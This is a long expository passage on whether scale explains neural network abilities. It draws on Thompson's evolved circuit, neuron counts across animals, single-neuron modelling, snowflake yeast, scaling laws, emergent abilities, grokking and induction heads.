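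Nisan and Schocken acknowledge that designers cannot prove many complex chips correct and have to rely on testing, which misses some errors. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide certain numbers incorrectly. Engineers traced the fault to missing entries in a table that the division circuit used. They could do so because the chip had a part for division and a specification of what that part should contain.

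Neural networks have layers too, but in a different sense. Their designers specify how many numbers pass from one layer to the next, and training determines what those numbers represent. There is no specification for what the 40th layer of a language model should pass to the 41st, so nobody can test the 40th against one. Training may still produce parts with distinct jobs, but researchers would have to discover them afterwards. That can be hard even in a system designed in layers, as researchers found when they applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor.

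### Thompson's evolved circuit

In an experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, a search process arranged the parts of a computer chip without these layers. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip whose cells can each perform different logical functions and connect in different ways to their four neighbours. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits determined its entire configuration.

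The task was to tell two tones apart, one at 1,000 cycles a second and the other at 10,000. The output had to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the lower tone lasts a million, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best configuration went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of configurations chosen with a preference for high scores. They often combined two parents, and each had two or three random changes. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored only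 whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, so small improvements did not raise the score.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it had only brief glitches on one tone, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks and none of his working time, since he was busy with another project.

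Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that didn't harm performance. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. For some the effect was slight, such as an occasional stray pulse, but fixing one cell, whose own output went nowhere, severely damaged performance. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects.

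Digital designers take care to keep such effects from mattering. They also follow rules that make each gate settle at a clear 0 or 1 before anything depends on it. The search had no such rules, and the circuit used the gates as what they physically are, electrical devices that vary continuously. Its wiring diagram showed every connection but left out other influences that the circuit needed.

The circuit was also suited to the temperatures at which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over a range of about 10°C, centred on about 31°C, that the chip had gone through during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the lower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

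When Thompson first moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. In later tests on a different chip of the same model, the circuit also performed worse. These published results are milder than the version people often retell, in which the circuit stopped working altogether on any other chip.

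The details of Thompson's search don't carry over to language models, which run as software on digital chips, so their parameters cannot exploit stray electrical effects in a particular chip. But training, like Thompson's search, keeps whatever improves the score, and the score reflects only the conditions tested. Nothing makes a search favor a mechanism that people can follow, or one that also works elsewhere, unless the procedure rewards it. Today's AI systems can also fail when conditions change.

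As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each configuration on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked under all these conditions would score well. AI developers have a similar reason to train on varied data, which helps with the kinds of variation they think to include.

Studying the circuit also helped, even though the core of its timing mechanism remained unknown. Later analysis showed how most of the circuit worked and that the apparently disconnected cells mattered because they adjusted delicate time delays in signals passing beside or through them. It also showed that the whole circuit returned to the same stable logical state during every cycle of the input. This made it very unlikely that the circuit would run well for weeks and then misbehave because of its own internal dynamics, a risk that no half-second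 test could have ruled out.

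## The comparison with brains and evolution

Nobody designed the brain in layers or wrote specifications for its parts. In that respect a trained network is more like a brain than an adder, and people who make the argument from scale often cite brains. A neuron, or nerve cell, receives electrical or chemical signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, and sometimes sends out a pulse of its own. A brain made of these cells can plan a journey, which no single neuron can do.

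If numbers are what matter, animals with more neurons should be able to do more. To test that, someone has to count the neurons.

### Counting neurons

Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In 2007, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent surveyed senior researchers, and none could cite an original source for the figure (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

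The usual method was to slice a brain thinly and count cells in samples of the slices. This is slow, and the samples need careful planning because some regions are far more crowded than others. Herculano-Houzel and Lent instead dissolve the tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves each cell's single nucleus intact. They then shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so the crowding no longer matters. A dye that sticks to DNA makes the nuclei visible under a microscope, and a second stain marks a protein that most neurons have and other cells lack.

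Suppose 100 nanolitres of the liquid contain 100 nuclei. Then each millilitre contains a million, and 50 millilitres came from 50 million cells. If half the nuclei carry the second stain, 25 million of those cells were neurons. In Muehlhauser's interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), Herculano-Houzel calls the liquid a soup and says that a human-sized brain takes about a month. The method loses the location of each neuron, but its totals seem sound. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) used it on the visual cortex from one side of a chimpanzee's brain, counted cells in slices from the other side, and got similar results.

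The first count of neurons in human brains, from 2009, averaged 86 billion across only four men, whose totals ran from about 79 to 95 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with so few brains, the true average for men could plausibly be between 73 and 99 billion. A later study by Lent's group, of five women aged 71 to 84, averaged 67 billion, and nobody has properly explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the original figure. Species often differ by much more than these estimates do, so the dispute matters less for comparisons between species.

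### A scaled-up primate brain

An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and some whales' brains weigh up to six times as much. If people are cleverer than elephants and whales, size alone can't be the reason. Many researchers therefore compared an animal's brain size with what is usual for a mammal of its body weight, and humans rank first by that measure. But capuchin monkeys score far above gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

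Herculano-Houzel answers that brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large. In primates, it is only 10 or 11 times as large. By the rodent rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. This difference could also explain why the capuchin monkey, with a 52-gram brain, behaves much more flexibly than the capybara, a giant rodent with a 75-gram brain.

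The human brain closely follows the scaling rule for primate brains. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel calls it "a scaled-up primate brain" and suggests that human abilities may come mostly from a very large number of neurons, put together as in other primates.

This is the closest match in biology to the argument from scale, but the words "in the ordinary primate way" are essential. She claims that more neurons help when they extend a primate brain, not that any 86 billion neurons would be enough.

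### Elephants, birds and bees

The same chapter predicted that humans would prove to have more neurons than any other animal. A year later, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) refuted this with a count of the neurons in the right half of one male African elephant's brain, doubled to estimate the total.

| Animal | Brain size | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
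|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | 8 billion (estimated) |
| Honeybee | 1 cubic millimetre | Under 1 million | Has no cortex |

The elephant had 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to thinking. Most mammals have about four neurons there for every one in the cerebral cortex, but this elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the extra neurons handle the trunk, which has a very sensitive tip and no bones or joints.

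Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues conclude that cognitive ability tracks the number of neurons in the cortex. She had predicted in 2009 that the elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than ours, so the focus on the cortex is not just a change made to save the theory. But it does abandon the simplest version of the idea, that ability depends on the total number of neurons. An elephant has 171 billion more neurons than a person and isn't cleverer, so it matters where the neurons are and what they connect to.

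Birds at first seem to show that the number of neurons matters more than the size of the brain. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016) points out that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, even though the macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

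The match between neuron count and ability is still loose. In one test of self-control, an animal has to reach food inside a transparent tube by going round to the open end instead of grabbing straight at it. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports perfect scores for both ravens and chimpanzees, although a chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large. The difference in neuron count is smaller, with about 1.2 billion in a raven's forebrain and an estimated 8 billion in a chimpanzee's cortex. A harder test might separate the two species, since both got the highest possible score on this one.

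Birds with similar neuron counts can also have differently organised brains. Parrots and songbirds have about the same number of forebrain neurons for their size. But *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* finds that parrots have 1.6 forebrain neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum, while songbirds have about one. Only parrots have a greatly enlarged relay between the two regions.

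Honeybees are the strongest counterexample to the idea that abstract thought needs huge numbers of neurons. In a typical experiment, a bee sees a colour at the entrance to a maze and gets sugar water if it chooses the matching colour inside. The experimenters then switch to things the bee has never seen, such as striped patterns. If it still picks the match, it has learned something about sameness and not just about particular colours. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes how bees pass such tests with fewer than a million neurons, and *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees* extends the work to rules about which of two objects is larger.

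It is less clear that the bees are thinking abstractly. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* shows that bees trained on a spatial rule could solve the task with stereotyped flight movements, inspecting one part of a pattern at a time. Recognizing sameness may also be simple. If neurons respond more weakly to something they have just responded to, a weak response indicates "same". *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* presents a model based on the layout of the insect brain that learns both sameness and difference. A small, well-arranged brain can evidently do some tasks that people thought needed a large one, perhaps because the tasks are easier than they look.

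Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, call neuron counts "noisy" predictors of cognition and only one factor among many. They were disputing Herculano-Houzel's proposal, based on its estimated neuron count, that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had abilities like a primate's. They point out that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, so many of the neurons may serve the needs of a larger body. The evidence within species is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains do better on some tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons don't.

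Some evidence is also shifting in Herculano-Houzel's favour. Caspar and colleagues had argued that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being cleverer. They withdrew the argument after *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) suggested that earlier whale counts were far too high.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object more fundamentally to the whole idea of the cortex as a general-purpose computer whose power depends on its size. That may go too far, since the number of neurons seems to be a fair guide to ability among animals with similar brains, such as monkeys and apes, though not among animals whose brains are organized differently.

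### One neuron compared with one unit

The argument from scale starts from simple parts, but a biological neuron is less simple than a unit in an artificial network. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how large the difference is. They used a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, sent random pulses to its synapses, and recorded when it fired, millisecond by millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the firing from the pulses alone.

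Small networks did badly. A good imitation took between five and eight layers. One with seven layers and 128 units in each was very accurate: given a millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the right one about 99% of the time. (The neuron is silent most of the time, so this doesn't mean that the network predicted 99% of the pulses.)

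Much of the difficulty came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor, which lets current into the cell. It responds much more strongly when nearby synapses are active together, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. A unit, by contrast, just adds its weighted inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single layer between input and output could match it.

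Human neurons seem even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size predict simulated human neurons less accurately than simulated rat neurons. Human neurons have larger, more complex branches, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply.

A neuron can also do the work of a threshold unit. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) used the classic learning rule for threshold units to train a simulated neuron to sort patterns into two groups. A neuron may also compute functions that no single threshold unit can. Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that branches of some human neurons respond strongly to a moderate input and more weakly to a larger one. In their simulation, a neuron with such branches could compute XOR,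 because either input alone activated the branch but both together did not.

A count of neurons leaves all this out, and so does a complete wiring diagram, such as the one biologists have for the worm *C. elegans*. Comparing a brain's 86 billion neurons with the number of units in a network is therefore misleading. We could instead count smaller, simpler parts, such as single receptors, but the brain has far more than 86 billion of those.

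Beniaguev, Segev and London's result also helps the argument from scale, though. About 900 units, suitably connected, reproduced a simulated neuron's firing quite closely. This weakens the objection that brains are capable only because neurons are much more complex than units. That complexity means that more units are needed to imitate a brain, but it doesn't show that units cannot do it. The evidence comes only from a simulation, which may leave out things that real neurons do.

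### Snowflake yeast

The complexity of neurons evolved, and before that, many-celled bodies evolved from single cells. William Ratcliff and his colleagues have watched a small version of that earlier change in the laboratory.

Researchers began with baker's yeast, which normally grows as single cells. Each day they let the yeast sink briefly through liquid, then moved only the yeast that had reached the bottom into fresh food. This favours clusters, which sink faster than single cells. A single mutation that disables a gene called ACE2 keeps new cells attached to their mother cells, producing a branching cluster shaped like a snowflake. These snowflake yeast can appear within a week, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*.

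As a cluster grows, its cells press against each other until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. All the cells in the branch descend from the one cell at its base, so they are nearly identical genetically. A mutation that changes cell shape therefore changes the whole cluster, and the daily sinking test can select among whole clusters.

Ratcliff's group also ran a longer experiment of 600 daily transfers, or roughly 3,000 generations, which *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* summarises. The yeast became 20,000 times larger than its ancestor, making it visible to the naked eye, and 10,000 times tougher. The cells packed less densely, which reduced the pressure between them, and the bonds between mother and daughter cells grew stronger. Finally the branches became entangled, so that many bonds had to break before anything came loose, whereas one broken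 bond had been enough to release a branch in the early clusters.

The researchers selected only for fast sinking, not for toughness or tangled branches, and they didn't need to know that entanglement would work. The first step, forming clusters, is also repeatable. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure with a distantly related yeast, and all ten populations formed clusters within about 70 generations.

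Other yeast reaches a visible size much more easily because its cells become stickier and clump together. But clumps can mix unrelated cells, and many biologists think that growth from a single cell is a better foundation for complex bodies. Two equally large groups of cells may therefore differ greatly in their potential to evolve complexity. Snowflake yeast shows that selection can produce a new physical arrangement without a designer, but this arrangement makes the cluster tough and gives it nothing like a brain's abilities.

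### Evolution, development and training

Evolution shapes the genes, development uses them to build the brain, and learning adjusts it. Training a neural network has something in common with all three processes, so comparing it to only one is misleading.

Gradient descent reduces an error that developers have defined, and it calculates a separate correction for every parameter. In natural selection, variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common without any defined error, and an organism's success or failure doesn't show which of its genes were responsible. Natural selection is closer to Thompson's search for a circuit than to the way developers train language models.

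Learning within a lifetime looks more like training, because experience changes the strength of synapses. But backpropagation in the brain would require synapses to receive information about errors far away. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats how a brain could do this as an open question. It also notes that networks trained to navigate have developed units resembling grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. So different processes can sometimes produce similar solutions, at least when the task is the same.

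Neural networks and brains also start out differently. Engineers choose a network's layers and connections, but its parameters start out random. A newborn brain already has a great deal of structure. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of moving objects, either alike or different. With very little experience and no rewards, the ducklings later preferred to follow new pairs with the same relation.

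Genes must encode rules for growing this structure, because the genome is too small to list every connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing a thousand connections for every neuron would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, half a million times what the genome can hold. A trained model's parameters, by contrast, are stored individually.

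Language models are trained on far more text than a person ever encounters. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, and a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had roughly 45,000 times as much. But people also see, touch, act and get answers to their questions, and they inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. People clearly need less text, but this comparison can't separate how much of the difference comes from better learning and how much from what they inherit.

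Brains also use much less energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, which is about 25 watts, or 4.4 megawatt-hours over 20 years. The Mistral model described earlier trained for two months on 4,000 chips. If each chip drew a kilowatt, training used about 5,800 megawatt-hours, roughly 1,300 times as much as the brain uses in those 20 years. But the company can copy the finished model at little cost, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

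### What biology adds to the argument from scale

Biology supports the second premise, that enough parts, suitably connected, can do what none of them can do alone. Unlike computers, it also shows that such an arrangement can arise without anyone designing it. This matters because nobody designs a trained network's parameters either.

The example of brains doesn't show that gradient descent will find an arrangement of simple parts that produces complex abilities. Evolution had different feedback and far more time, and it worked with living cells. We also notice its successes more than its failures, though most mutations don't improve anything and many lineages died out. Animal neuron counts don't justify predicting a network's abilities from its size, either. They predict abilities only roughly even among animals, whose neurons are similar and already arranged by evolution.

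### Familiar minds and new ones

People rely on one another every day even though they can't follow how each other's brains work. They can do this partly because they have long experience with creatures built like themselves.

A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers very few of the situations a new driver will meet. It is informative only because the examiner already knows a lot about people. Someone who can park and stop at traffic lights will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. The same person will see badly in fog and drive worse when tired. The examiner does not test any of this, because billions of other people have already shown what to expect.

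According to the argument for caution, behaviour in untested conditions depends on the mechanism. Nobody can fully describe the mechanism in a new driver's head, but we have good reason to think it is the same kind as in other drivers. People share nearly all their genes, their brains developed in much the same way, and they grew up in broadly similar surroundings. Other drivers' records are therefore relevant to how a new driver will behave.

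Animals are less like us than other people are, but we have long experience with some of them. People have lived with dogs for well over 10,000 years, have bred them to be manageable, and know that a growl may come before a bite. With less familiar animals, we more often misjudge what success at a task means, as the experiments with bees suggest.

A new kind of AI system does not resemble us as other people do, and it has no long track record. When a person passes a difficult medical exam, we can safely assume they have many simpler abilities that the exam never tested. We cannot assume this of a network that passes, because it may have reached the answers in a different way. Its fluent prose is also weaker evidence of a humanlike mind than the same prose from a stranger, because its makers trained it to predict what people write.

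Users can gain experience with a new system, but further training changes its parameters, and their experience then applies only as far as the new version resembles the old one. Familiarity with other people also helps us know when not to rely on them. Airlines limit pilots' hours because we know that tired people make mistakes, and banks require two signatures on large payments because we know that one person might be tempted to steal. People have to discover which precautions a new kind of system needs.

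## What scale does to neural networks

Neuron counts are only a rough guide to ability, partly because nobody can grow the same brain at different sizes to compare them. With neural networks, researchers can train small, medium and large versions of the same design on the same text, measure each version's error, and fit a curve to the results.

### Predicting the average error

The error on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text and call the result the loss. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls smoothly as models grow. By one of their formulas, ten times as much computation, efficiently used, lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly 600,000 times as much computation.

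Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that separates the effects of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five numbers, E, A, B, a and b, come from fitting the formula to the losses of more than 400 trained models. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "my favourite colour is". A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having limited parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from training on limited text.

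*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants to E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The table applies them to Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models trained with about the same amount of computation.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
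| Unavoidable error (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Error from limited size (A/Nᵃ) | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Error from limited data (B/Dᵇ) | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which raises its loss by about 0.03, but training on more text lowers it by almost 0.06. The net difference looks small. Gopher's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equivalent to a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla's to a choice among 7.2. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, more than 7 points better than Gopher.

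The formula also predicts diminishing returns. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would need a hundred times the computation, and its predicted loss would be 1.89.

### Corrections to the scaling laws

For a tenfold increase in computation, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Developers had followed the 2020 recommendation and trained several models of very different sizes on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

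Part of the disagreement came from the schedule for step sizes, which usually shrink towards the end of training. The 2020 team used the same schedule for every run, so its measurements partway through a run made shorter training look less effective than it can be. Later researchers found other causes, including how each team counted parameters and tuned its smallest models.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens of training text per parameter, while the corrected ones give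 about 20, the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla.

The advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and still reached much the same recommendation. However, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the team's three methods.

A smooth curve also depends on skilled tuning. Before training a network, developers choose settings such as the size of each training step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different numbers of combinations of settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With only 4 combinations per size they could find no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law became clear with 64, and their estimate of it became accurate with 256. So a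 scaling law describes the best results researchers can get from a design at each size, and a badly tuned network may fall well short of them.

### Abrupt abilities and the scoring rule

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, but people usually want to know how well a model does on a particular task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities as emergent on tasks where models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then did much better. Their paper received more than 5,500 citations within about four years, according to *Emergence*.

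Three-digit addition is a well-known example. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family of 2020, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule produces most of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. If an answer has ten tokens, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all ten right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

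| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 has made a lot of progress, but its test score rises from almost zero to about a third. The same reasoning makes the jump in addition scores look less sudden, though still large. If every answer had three digits and the model produced each one independently, per-digit accuracies of 20%, 43% and 93% would give scores of 0.8%, 8% and 80%.

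Schaeffer and colleagues found support for this in the GPT-3 models, which improved smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums. More than 92% of the abrupt abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

This is a strong argument against reading every jump as a sudden change inside the network, but it matters less to someone who has to use the answers. An accountant can't use a total with only most of its digits right, so for the accountant the model still goes from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of scale.

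Schaeffer's objection explains many of the reported jumps, but some remain under smoother scores. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. The pattern persisted when the researchers scored the probabilities behind the models' answers.

### Luck in training

Most scaling studies train one network at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, which differed only in chance factors such as their random starting parameters. These small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the sums laid out to make the task easier, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

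At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that handled them badly. As the networks grew, the share that did well rose gradually. Anyone who trained just one network at each size might see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, based on the worst error on any token of the answer.

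Networks with only one layer were perfect at sums of the lengths they had trained on, but they never managed longer ones, however wide the networks were.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomised part of the final layers and trained the models further, 80 times for each setting. They trained the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all scored at least about as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run succeeded at 10%.

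The groups differed largely in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice form, a rather modest ability. The experiment also can't show how much today's largest models would vary if someone trained them again. But it gives a good reason not to assume that two networks with the same size, design and data will behave alike in new conditions, so testers would have to check each one.

### Predicting a particular ability

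Developers want to predict what a larger model will be able to do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, as models grew, performance got worse, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

The trend for a task can also depend on how researchers set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one team found that performance rose and fell as models improved. Another team found a clean scaling law, but its setup differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may make these predictions more dependable. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports accurate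 predictions from a formula that includes computation and the text supplied with the question, but it tested the formula only on versions of two older models.

A model's loss is a better guide to its abilities than its size alone. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that two models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This helps a developer who already has one of the models predict what the other can do, but not what the first model to reach a new, lower loss will be able to do.

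When OpenAI published the losses of its own models in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He seems to be right about most abilities, though OpenAI had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems.

A fitted curve can't explain why an ability appears, either. In two cases, researchers looked inside networks during training and found what had changed.

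### Learning to add on a clock

The first case is called "grokking". A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it starts to get the new ones right.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. For instance, 60 + 80 gives 27, because 140 is 27 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had memorised that 30% within about 1,400 passes through the data, but took thousands more passes to become accurate on the rest.

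Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it added by using rotations. The method is like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

1. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150 degrees (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5).
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. The rules are the ones taught in school, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here they give 0.5 and 0.87, the position of 2 o'clock.
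3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. It does the same on other circles, where each number is several times further round, and adds up the scores. If each hour is 150 degrees, 2 still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. Over the two circles, 2 has a total of 2 and its neighbours have 0.

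The last step matters more with 113 numbers. On a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so the right answer would barely stand out. The network used five circles. Its performance collapsed when researchers removed the parts of its calculation that belonged to those circles, but not when they removed other parts.

The researchers could then follow how the method developed during training. It grew gradually over a long period in which accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy stayed poor because the memorised answers also affected the output. The training procedure's penalty on large parameters eventually removed those answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply, long after the method had begun to form.

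This network was tiny, and its jump came from more training with the same number of parameters and examples, so it doesn't show that language models acquire abilities in the same way. The network could handle pairs it had never seen because the rotation method works for every pair, whereas a memorised list would work only for the pairs on it.

### Induction heads

The second case comes from language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier in a text to the current position. Two kinds of head can work together to continue a pattern that has already appeared.

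Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

1. In an early layer, a head copies information about each token to the position just after it. The position of "Okafor" now holds a record that the token before it was "Ms".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ms" looks for an earlier position with a record of "Ms" as the preceding token. It finds the position of "Okafor".
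3. The induction head copies "Okafor" from that position and raises its probability as the next word.

This works for names that never appeared in the training data, and even for repeated sequences of random tokens. But if the second "Ms" introduces somebody new, the induction head predictably pushes the model towards the wrong name.

Step 2 uses the record left by step 1, so the mechanism normally needs at least two layers. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models. In the deeper models, the heads formed in a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The whole change appeared as only a small bump in the total loss curve.

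The evidence is strongest for small models. When the researchers switched off the induction heads in small models, much of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. They also changed the design so that a single layer could match a token with the one before it, and one-layer models then developed the ability too. For larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and the ability appeared at about the same time.

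This case and the one-layer networks that could not add longer numbers both show that the number of parameters does not by itself determine what a network can do. Widening a single layer adds parameters but not the second step that the method needs. The argument from scale requires parts that are "suitably connected", which here means that one layer feeds into a second.

### Scale and better algorithms

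Developers have increased scale enormously since 2020, but they have also improved how they train and design models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan (2026) credited these algorithmic improvements with most of the recent growth in capability. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

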